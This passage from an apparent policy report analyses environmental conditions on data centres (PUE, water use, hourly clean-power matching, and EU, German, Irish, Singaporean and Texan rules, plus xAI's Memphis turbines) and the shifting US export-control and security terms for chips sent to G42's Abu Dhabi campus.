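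PUE also depends on how full the building is. If the same building needs a constant 10 MW of overhead plus 0.15 MW for each megawatt of computing, its PUE is 1.25 at its full load of 100 MW of computing and 1.48 at 30 MW. A limit that applied from the first day could fail an efficient building whose tenants had not arrived yet, so the condition needs a grace period or a test at full load.

PUE does not measure how efficient the computers are, and Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the new EU rating for leaving this out. An operator might replace 100 MW of servers with newer ones that do the same work on 80 MW. If the overhead falls from 25 MW to 22 MW, the site uses 23 MW less, but its PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.275. A condition that also capped total electricity use would give the operator credit for the new servers.

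Water has a similar problem. Many sites cool their equipment by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Compare an evaporative design (PUE 1.15, WUE 1.0) with a dry one (PUE 1.35, WUE 0.05), and suppose the power station evaporates one litre for each kilowatt-hour it generates:

| Litres per kilowatt-hour of computing | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| At the data centre | 1.00 | 0.05 |
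| At the power station | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Total | 2.15 | 1.40 |

The dry design still uses less water overall, but 96% of the water it uses evaporates at the power station, where the operator's meter cannot record it. The design also needs 17% more electricity, which a government might accept in a dry region but probably shouldn't in a rainy one with a coal-fired grid. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) warns that water usage effectiveness (WUE) may not distinguish between sources of water or account for local shortages. A permit can address both problems by specifying the water source and capping the volume used in the driest months.

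### Clean power by the year and by the hour

Under annual matching, a company can claim that it runs on clean power if it buys as much clean electricity over the year as it uses. Hourly matching requires it to cover each hour's use with clean power generated in that hour.

A constant load of 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Suppose the operator buys its whole annual use from a solar farm that runs ten hours a day. While the sun shines, the farm has to average 240 MW, so 140 MW goes to other customers. For the remaining 14 hours the campus runs on whatever the grid supplies. The operator has matched 100% of its use by the year. To calculate the hourly share, a verifier takes the smaller of the load and the clean supply in each hour, adds these up and divides by the total load:

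(10 hours × 100 MW) ÷ 2,400 MWh ≈ 42%

That is the maximum, because the farm will produce less than 100 MW on some mornings and under heavy cloud. A battery could raise this limit, but a second solar farm would not, because it would run in the same ten hours. If the battery lost 15% of the energy it stored, the farm would need to average about 265 MW over those hours instead of 240 MW, and the battery would have to supply 100 MW for 14 hours every night.

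If gas-fired plants supply the campus at night, that generation emits about 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, or 204,000 tonnes a year. Under annual matching, the operator reports none of these emissions. Defenders of annual matching can reply that the surplus solar power replaces gas elsewhere during the day. That argument is good where the grid burns gas at noon, but poor where solar output already exceeds demand.

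The revoked clean-power terms for US federal land would have required data centres to match their electricity use with clean generation hour by hour. To check this, a verifier needs hourly meter records and a registry that cancels each hour's certificate so that nobody else can claim it.

### Whether the purchase adds supply

Matching electricity use hour by hour and adding new supply are separate requirements, so a contract intended to secure both must state both. An operator could match every hour of the year with electricity from a forty-year-old dam that would have produced the same power anyway, and the dam's former customers might now rely on gas. To test for new supply, a lender could ask for the dates when the generator began operating and when the operator agreed to buy from it. A power purchase agreement that was signed before construction and that the generator's bank relied on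 is better evidence than a certificate bought afterwards.

Data centres in the EU's first reporting round described 87% of their energy as renewable, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The average site reported about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours from guarantees of origin, which are tradable certificates for renewable electricity, and 5.3 million from power purchase agreements. The median site reported no power purchase agreement. According to the European Commission's assessment, outliers or mistaken units may have distorted the average for power purchase agreements. Even so, much of the 87% evidently depends on certificates, which may come from old plants.

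A new EU label, described below, will list purchases from new capacity separately. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that the indicators for these purchases have conditions on time, place and the age of the plant. Under the July draft that Linklaters summarises, an ordinary certificate does not have to match when the electricity is used and may come from a connected neighbouring electricity market.

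### The accounting rules for purchased electricity

Many companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which classes emissions from purchased electricity as "Scope 2". The existing rules let companies match their electricity use with clean power on an annual basis. A proposed revision would require the clean power to be generated in the same region and hour as the electricity use.

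Google supports stricter rules, but Mike Nolan of the energy company Schneider Electric argues in pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that making them mandatory would be counterproductive, because many places lack hourly data and most companies have no staff to process it. He accepts that large technology companies have the resources, so his objection is much stronger for a chain of shops than for a 1,000 MW campus. An exemption for small buyers would answer most of it.

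Some evidence suggests the dispute has already discouraged investment. Companies signed 10% fewer power purchase agreements in 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in pv magazine's *GHG Protocol uncertainty is cooling solar corporate PPA market, says Renewabl CEO* (2026). JP Cerda, who runs a platform for trading such contracts, suggests uncertainty about the revision may be the reason. But the United States was also cutting short its tax credits for renewable energy, so the fall doesn't show how much effect the accounting rules had.

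The GHG Protocol's organisers plan to hold the next consultation on the revision in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028, according to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* (2026). These dates come from a plan, published in July, to merge their rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization. They appear to replace the timetable in Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), which reported on the same day that a second consultation would follow later in 2026 and the standard in 2027. Miljö & Utveckling's *GHG Protocol uppdaterar planen för nya klimatredovisningsstandarder* reports that the first consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Many respondents asked for the changes to be phased in and for existing contracts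 to be protected.

Other bodies are moving sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). A lender can write the hourly formula into the loan without waiting for new standards. That is safer than requiring "compliance with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol", since nobody signing a ten-year loan in 2026 knows what the Protocol will require in 2029.

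The Protocol counts emissions from gas that a company burns in its own turbines on the campus as direct emissions, not Scope 2, and renewable certificates do not cancel them. If a campus generates 90% of its electricity from its own gas and buys the other 10% with certificates, its operator could truthfully state that all the electricity it *buys* is renewable. A carbon condition should therefore cover every source that supplies the site, including generators that belong to another company or stand just outside the site.

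### Reporting and rating in the EU

Since September 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report to a European database. They report power usage effectiveness (PUE), water usage effectiveness (WUE), the share of energy that others reuse as waste heat, and the share that comes from renewable sources. Operators report separately for each data centre on a campus. National authorities and the Commission can see the individual reports, but the public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages.

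Compliance was poor in the first year. The Commission's assessment counted 770 reports from an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%. Germany supplied 335 of an estimated 456, Ireland 18 of 123 and Czechia none. The 35% is uncertain because about 100 of the reports came from sites below the 500-kilowatt threshold and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 exceed it.

Some operators had practical reasons for not reporting. A landlord that provides only space and power may not have its tenants' data, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. But several of the largest cloud companies have declined to report and have told their landlords not to report buildings in which they are the only tenant, according to Uptime Institute (2026). They fear the data will not stay confidential, and this fear has some basis because the Netherlands published all its 2024 forms. The Green Web Foundation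 knew of no consequences for failing to report, according to its *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*.

The industry's voluntary scheme looks far more successful. More than 80 operators, with 90% of Europe's data-centre capacity, have joined the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, and 95% of them passed its first reporting round. Its targets include a PUE of 1.3 for new data centres, or 1.4 in warm climates. The Pact's participation figure does not necessarily conflict with the Commission's, since the first measures capacity and the second counts sites. But the 95% pass rate comes from the industry's own scheme, and it is hard to assess when so many sites are missing from the public one.

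On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a second regulation, which will give each reporting data centre an annual label with grades for PUE and WUE. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. In the drafts, grade A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and a WUE of 0.10 or less, and a site gets a G if its PUE is above 1.90 or its WUE is above 1.00. The example campus, with a PUE of 1.25, would just get a B for energy. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) reports that operators will also have to declare how their water use relates to local water stress, but the label will not disclose a site's total electricity use. The label sets no limit on energy or water use, and sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

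National authorities will have time to check the submissions before the database issues the labels. Independent auditing may come later, because the Commission must consider it in a review due by the end of 2028. Until then, a bank that offers cheaper credit for a grade B should reserve the right to read the meters. A developer can apply voluntarily for a label before its data centre opens, using the figures it expects to reach after two years. From the first year of operation, it must report measured figures.

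The Commission's next step is to set binding minimum standards for new and refurbished data centres. It is consulting on them until 14 December 2026 and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, had already called such standards premature because regulators lack reliable data from several reporting rounds. Regulators do lack this data, but partly because large cloud companies refused to report it. Postponing the standards for lack of data would give operators a reason to keep withholding it.

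### Germany, Ireland and Singapore

Germany already has binding limits. Under the Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, a data centre that opens from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. (The Commission's assessment gives 1.3, which it took from the government's draft.) Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. From 2027, all sites must cover their electricity use with renewable power, but only as an annual total, so the solar farm in the earlier example would satisfy the law.

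New sites must also pass on part of their energy as waste heat. The share is 10% for sites that open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. For a campus drawing 1,000 MW, 20% would be about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough to heat some 146,000 homes at 12,000 kilowatt-hours each. Few sites that size have that many homes nearby, so the act exempts an operator if the nearby heating network does not accept its offer within six months, or if it has an agreement with a local authority that plans to build a network. A verifier would need to check the offer as well as the heat meter, since an operator could price the heat too high for anyone to want it.

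Breaches can lead to fines of up to €100,000. For 100 MW of computing, a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2 wastes 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost almost €9 million at €100 per megawatt-hour. The electricity bill is therefore a much stronger incentive than the fine. Operators pay no such bill for wasting heat, so the fine matters more there, even though it is small. Despite the small fines, Germany's 73% reporting rate was the highest in the EU. National law probably helped, although the German figure includes sites as small as 300 kilowatts and the authorities submitted it late.

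Ireland attaches its conditions to the grid connection. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided that a new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the demand it has requested. It must also meet 80% of its annual use with power from new renewable projects in Ireland, after a transition of up to six years, and report on its progress every year. The grid operator can refuse a connection if the generation or storage is missing. It has much less leverage over the renewable share, because that requirement takes effect after the data centre has been running for years. The generation requirement may also increase emissions, because gas turbines are the obvious way to generate power on demand.

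Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and, from 2022, let developers compete for a small amount of new capacity. The first competition required a PUE of 1.3 or better and the highest rating under the government's green-building scheme. In July 2023 the authorities awarded about 80 MW to four of more than 20 applicants. A second round, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 MW. It lowers the PUE limit to 1.25 at full load and requires at least half of the power to come from approved green sources. Competition gives developers a reason to offer more than the minimum, so the award has to let the government test the finished site and take back unused capacity if the site falls short of the offer.

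| Scheme | Requirement | Evidence | Verifier | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Annual report from 500 kW, no performance limit | Operator's own measurements | National authorities | None known in the first round |
| Germany | PUE of 1.2 and 10 to 20% heat reuse for new sites | Annual report, energy management system | Federal energy-efficiency authorities | Fine of up to €100,000 |
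| Ireland | Matching generation or storage, 80% new renewables | Connection application, annual report | Grid operators and regulator | No connection |
| Singapore | PUE of 1.25 at full load, half green power | Design figures, green-building certificate | Economic and digital development agencies | No capacity award |

### xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

A permit dispute in the United States shows that a data-centre project can advance while regulators and courts are still deciding which rules apply. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, needed power for its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the grid could supply it. At the first site it ran as many as 35 gas turbines that, according to the civil-rights organisation NAACP, had no permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 of them and obtained permits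 for the other 15.

xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote in July 2025 that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and it did not require an air permit for them. The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, more than that of most power stations. There were 59 turbines by July and 69 by October.

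The regulator had allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months. When the permanent, permitted plant fell behind schedule, the regulator gave some of them another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The regulator maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. In June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security and that only the federal government could decide whether such suits continue. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October.

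On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over its Colossus 2 turbines. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction, and xAI could still win the case. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

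Published estimates of the pollution vary because the number of turbines kept growing. The complaint estimated that at least 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year, or up to 63 tons each, of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. At that rate, 69 turbines would emit about 4,300 tons, not far from the NAACP's later figure of more than 5,000. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and no court has confirmed them.

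The ruling came 15 months after xAI began installing the turbines. The Clean Air Act allows civil penalties of roughly $124,000 a day for each violation. A single violation over that whole period would therefore cost at most about $57 million, less than 0.3% of the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven. A court could treat each turbine as a separate violation, which would make the penalty substantial. Even then, a company racing to train a model might accept the penalty, because only an order to switch off the turbines would threaten its schedule.

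A lender or landlord could have required final air permits for every generator supplying the campus, in any state, before releasing money for the chips. It would not have needed to settle the legal dispute to do so. The regulator's letter would not have met this condition, which would also have covered the turbines across the state line.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre that wanted to join the grid. ERCOT paused a study of its first group of large customers, called Batch Zero, that day. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more.

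More than 1,800 projects in the queue had requested over 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The record peak for the whole Texas grid, set in July, was 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Many of the requests were speculative. When ERCOT sorted projects in September, it conditionally put 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from Batch Zero.

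The Texas audit of new data centres covers each project's financing, expected power use, on-site generation, water use and reuse, owners, and measures against noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). This evidence is useful, but the list doesn't state what a project must show to be approved. A developer can answer every question without knowing which answers would lead to the refusal of a grid connection. Without stated requirements, making approval depend on the audit is closer to delaying projects than to setting a condition on them.

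In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state environmental agency had resumed issuing them by 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign, as of 28 November, that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

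In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard connection contract that would require large customers to disclose their energy and water use and pay for their own connection equipment. ERCOT and the commission's staff could audit them, and ERCOT could reassign their grid capacity in specified circumstances. The contract would provide the verifier, the access and the consequence that the governor's letter lacked. But it would not limit a campus's water use or set a standard for how clean its power must be.

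### Delay and displaced emissions

Developers object that environmental terms slow construction, and Texas is a good example. Developers had until 24 July to post security of $50,000 per megawatt for Batch Zero, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW campus. Ten days later the process stopped. At the earlier estimate of $200 million a month, a four-month wait for connection would have cost investors in a finished campus of that size about $800 million. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and its reliability assessment.

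The pause may also lead to more pollution. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers who prioritise speed to consider options outside ERCOT's process. In practice, that often means on-site gas turbines, as at Southaven. Waiting times of more than five years for some large turbines limit this option for now, though smaller ones on trailers are evidently easier to get.

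Emissions can also move abroad. While Singapore was approving no new data centres, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in the region. Singapore's grid runs mostly on gas and emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the grid in peninsular Malaysia also burns a lot of coal and emits roughly 0.7. A data centre in Singapore with a PUE of 1.3 therefore emits 0.52 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of computing, and one in Johor with a PUE of 1.4 emits 0.98, so moving work from Singapore to Johor would have nearly doubled its emissions.

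I find this the most convincing evidence for the objection, but it is easy to overstate. Johor has cheaper land and power, and Singapore could never have hosted all the data centres that Johor has attracted. Singapore's freeze was also a ban on new capacity rather than an efficiency rule. EU forecasts are some evidence against the objection, since the Commission expects data-centre capacity to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030. But the EU has so far required only reports, so the forecasts are weak evidence of how developers would respond to strict limits.

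A PUE limit causes little delay if the designers know it before they order the cooling equipment. Common standards across neighbouring countries, such as the EU's planned minimum, give developers less reason to build across a border instead. Requirements for new clean power cause longer delays because someone has to build the power station. A government can reduce this delay by connecting a 1,000 MW campus in blocks of 100 MW and releasing each block when enough new supply is running. The developer can then earn money from the first building while it finishes the wind farm for the fifth.

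## How the conditions on the Abu Dhabi campus changed from 2024 to 2026

The US government at first released chips to Abu Dhabi in stages too, approving a limited number under licences with security terms. In July 2026 it let the main Emirati buyers order as many as they liked until April 2027. By July 2026 the terms had been set out in turn in a company agreement, a press release, confidential licences and a voluntary monitoring plan. Outsiders could check very little of what was in any of them.

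### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, together with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement seems to be between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

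Microsoft would have been responsible for holding G42 to these standards, although a finding that G42 had broken them would also have hurt Microsoft's investment. The embassy lists the four subjects but gives no test, deadline or penalty for any of them, so an outsider can't judge whether G42 has complied.

The US licence requirement was a stronger control. According to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, G42 removed its Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments under pressure from the Biden administration, and got better access to American technology in return. G42 evidently understood what it had to do and what it would get, although the transfer to Lunate suggests the demand was not strict enough.

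### The May 2025 framework

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus and promised "robust" security standards without naming any. According to the US Department of Commerce press release, the UAE would also invest in digital infrastructure in the United States, and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to do so.

The release does not give an amount or a ratio between the two sides' projects. The embassy cites a $1.4 trillion commitment for the whole partnership. It also quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises Cisco, saying that Gulf states want to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American data centres.

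Matching investment would be fairly easy to verify if the governments had defined what counts. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. An inspector could measure the computing capacity added in New York, but MGX's money might pay for new data centres in Texas or for salaries. Verifying even a precise investment condition would not show whether the campus in Abu Dhabi was secure.

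### Six months without settled terms

Five people briefed on the project told Reuters in June 2025 that American officials had not yet decided on the security conditions for the chips or how to enforce the agreement, The New Arab reports. Abu Dhabi had pledged to align its national security rules with Washington's, including safeguards against diversion, but some American officials doubted that it could keep the technology from US adversaries, whatever its intentions.

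Two sources expected the United States to ban Chinese technology from the site and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there. An inspector could check compliance with both terms by examining the equipment and the staff list. Neither term appears in the May press release or the July 2026 export rule, though officials may have put them in licences.

The administration also said that American companies would operate the data centres. Khazna now runs the buildings, while American tenants may run the computers inside them. Whether this satisfies the statement depends on whether "operate" means running the buildings, the computers or both. The difference is very important for security because either company could let an intruder in, one through physical access and the other through logins.

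### The November 2025 approvals

The Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025. EnterpriseAM reports that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell model. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions 35,000 Blackwell chips for the two companies, which could be read as a combined total.

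The electricity figures support a limit of 35,000 chips per company. According to Just Security, the chips were enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, which is closer to that capacity than the 35 megawatts half as many would draw.

G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 500,000, so 35,000 would fill 7% of it, and G42 would have needed 13 or 14 more approvals of the same size to fill the rest. Before each one, the department could have examined how G42 had used the previous batch.

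The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approvals. Export licences are normally confidential, and the public knows little else about the terms. They had more force than the May framework because the department could at least refuse further chips if the reports were unsatisfactory.

The department also reportedly withheld its approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Combining the two demands can weaken the security demand. An official who needs the investment has a reason to accept a weak security report, and an operator may find it easier to spend money than to change who can log in.

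Deliveries were slow. Only a first batch of undisclosed size had reached G42 before the rules changed in July 2026.

### The Regulated Technology Environment and the Common Operating Picture

In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. Its two main parts are a secure place to run the chips and a system for showing American officials what happens there.

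The secure place is the Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 says the environment controls who can enter and log in, screens staff, keeps continuous logs and separates regulated work from the rest. It also says the controls follow the "principles" of NIST's catalogue. That catalogue leaves some details for each organisation to set, so an auditor would need to know what G42 chose before testing the controls.

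The Common Operating Picture is meant to be a continuous record of where each chip is, who physically controls it and whether its use is authorised.

G42 plans to track computing cryptographically, down to individual tokens, to show that its use is authorised. A signed record might show that an account generated a billion tokens, but not that a company in Shenzhen owned the account, so G42 would still have to check its customers. G42's announcement also does not specify how the tracking would treat work that produces no text, such as a weather simulation.

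Official descriptions differ on how much of this exists. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a 26 March meeting of the two governments' working group, the State Department called the environment "already operational" but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the operating picture. The UAE Embassy later wrote that G42 was piloting the operating picture, but the same page describes the tracking of every token in the present tense, as if it were already complete.

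The safest reading is that the environment is operating, the operating picture is in a pilot, and full cryptographic tracking is still an intention. None of these accounts mentions an independent audit. The State Department's use of the word "operational" is better evidence than G42's announcement, but the department was also trying to maintain good relations with an ally and published no test results.

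### Voluntary, but tied to chip access

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee in February. He said it "sets a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis" and could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, also reports that Helberg said the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China.

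A month later, Helberg's department reaffirmed that the UAE would continue to get American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The two statements are compatible because G42 could choose how to demonstrate its compliance, and the Commerce Department could refuse the next licence if it was not convinced. G42 therefore had a strong reason to keep demonstrating compliance voluntarily for as long as it needed licences.

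Because the scheme is voluntary, American officials have no right of access. G42 decides what they see and can stop showing it to them. The data also come from G42's own systems, so officials would need other records to check them against. Nvidia's shipping records would be a good start, along with its Fleet Intelligence reports if Core42 has to install that tool.

### The March 2026 strikes

The measures in G42's plan protect chips and data from thieves and forbidden customers. In March 2026, Iranian air attacks on data centres in the UAE hit two Amazon Web Services facilities and damaged two of the company's zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. Amazon keeps its zones separate so that the others can keep running if one fails. In September it said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones.

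Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had just hit its Bahraini data centres again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

Guards and fences can protect a site against intruders but can't stop a missile. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put the cost of fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million per site. The government is responsible for air defence, so a lender can't sensibly make Khazna provide it. The lender could instead require insurance and a copy of essential data at a distant site. A verifier could test the copy by choosing some files without warning and timing how long the operator takes to restore them.

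The condition requiring distant copies conflicts with the security rules for AI models. A second copy of the weights helps a tenant recover from a strike, but it also gives thieves another place to steal them from. A reasonable contract might require distant copies of hospital records but let a company keep its most valuable model in one well-guarded building and accept the risk of losing it.

Governments may also not want their data under a foreign country's control. Estonia keeps copies of its main databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. Emirati officials have shown interest in such "digital embassies", but no Gulf state has one yet. The same protection would keep out American inspectors unless the Emirati government had agreed in advance to admit them.

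A strike would also complicate the chip count. If a fire destroyed a hall with 2,000 chips, an operator could claim to have lost 2,300 and sell the other 300. The verifier would need a recent inventory and quick access to the wreckage.

War also makes the campus more expensive. The Just Security article assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, or $150 million a year on $30 billion. Under these assumptions, it projects that a UAE data centre would earn less than one in the United States. Satellite images nevertheless showed construction continuing at Stargate UAE. The extra costs may make some lenders more cautious, but a state-backed developer can keep building without those lenders.

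### Open access from July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group for the closest US partners in export control. According to Semafor, no other Middle Eastern state has this status. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a chip shipment to the country still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are approved.

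| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Others | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

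The list is easy to check against shipping papers. The government's place on it does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Khazna is not on the list by name, and the rule expressly extends approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. Khazna can presumably house chips that belong to OpenAI or Oracle, but an exporter should get legal advice before sending chips to Khazna itself.

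The rule sets no security standard for G42's data centres and requires no reports on how G42 uses the chips. According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. Approved buyers still have to obey the general rules on forbidden uses and users, so The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* overstates the change when it says that the administration removed "all restrictions" on sales to the Emirati government. But BIS lost its main opportunity to ask questions before each delivery. It expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year for all goods going to the UAE.

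BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. The eight American companies have assets and executives within reach of US prosecutors, and they have their own reasons to protect their models. These are good reasons for requiring fewer licences from Microsoft, but weaker ones for doing the same with G42, whose controlling shareholder is the UAE's national security adviser.

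Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The abolished Data Center VEU programme also gave the Defense and Energy departments a role. Officials can read a security plan in 30 days, but they probably can't test whether a large campus follows it.

The rule also eases investment under the 2025 framework. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) says the rule reduces some of the notices that investors must file with CFIUS.

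### The requirement to become a US company

G42 and Core42 will need new approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Law firms have given two different dates for this deadline, but the published rule uses 6 April in both its explanation and its list of approved buyers.

The two passages also differ on what would end the companies' approval. The explanation links the loss of approval to their nationality, while the note to the list ends their authorisation on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the note's literal wording, G42 could become American in March and still lose its access in April if BIS gave no notice. BIS would presumably prevent that, but G42's lenders may want to see the notice before relying on it.

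The rule does not define a US company. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. Registering a holding company in Delaware would take days and change almost nothing, whereas selling a majority of G42 to American investors would change who controls it. The Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have indicated a plan for majority American ownership, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a sale in September. G42 says only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and continuously assesses its options.

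American ownership would make it easier for US authorities to demand records. It would also damage one of G42's products, computing that foreign governments can use without coming under American law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

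Even a complete change of ownership would not show who uses the chips. The US government may value the clause more as a bargaining tool, because the expiry forces G42 to return for approval while the two governments are also negotiating over investment and defence. The US government could have used the expiry date to require an independent audit of the Regulated Technology Environment.

The expiry also leaves nine months in which purchases are unlimited. If Nvidia can deliver in time, G42 could fill its share of the first two buildings before April. The threat of stopping further shipments would then matter mainly for later buildings.

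### Staff warnings and alleged conflicts of interest

Later in July, Politico reported that Commerce Department staff had advised against easing the restrictions in 2025. Two second-hand summaries, Mail.ru's *Politico* in Russian and Kayhan's *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE’s Role in Terrorist War on Iran* in English, agree on the main points. The staff feared that China would gain access to sensitive technology, described the UAE as the region's main diversion point, and warned that third parties could get into unsecured systems that G42 relied on. They also objected to executives at G42's partners who had past ties to Chinese technology companies.

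Kayhan is a hardline Iranian newspaper with an interest in embarrassing both governments, so its version needs care. The two summaries also differ on whether G42 still uses Huawei equipment. Mail.ru writes that it does, while Kayhan refers to an earlier dependence, which fits better with the reported removal of that equipment.

According to Mail.ru, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, and other senior officials received the reports and disregarded them. The staff wrote the reports in 2025, and G42 may have fixed some of the weaknesses when it built its new environment. The public has seen neither the full reports nor an audit that would show what has changed.

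The administration defends the decision on other grounds. In its announcement, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse, and the rule also refers to Emirati help in the war against Iran. Kessler told a House committee that the change was "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said it advanced decades of dependable cooperation. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

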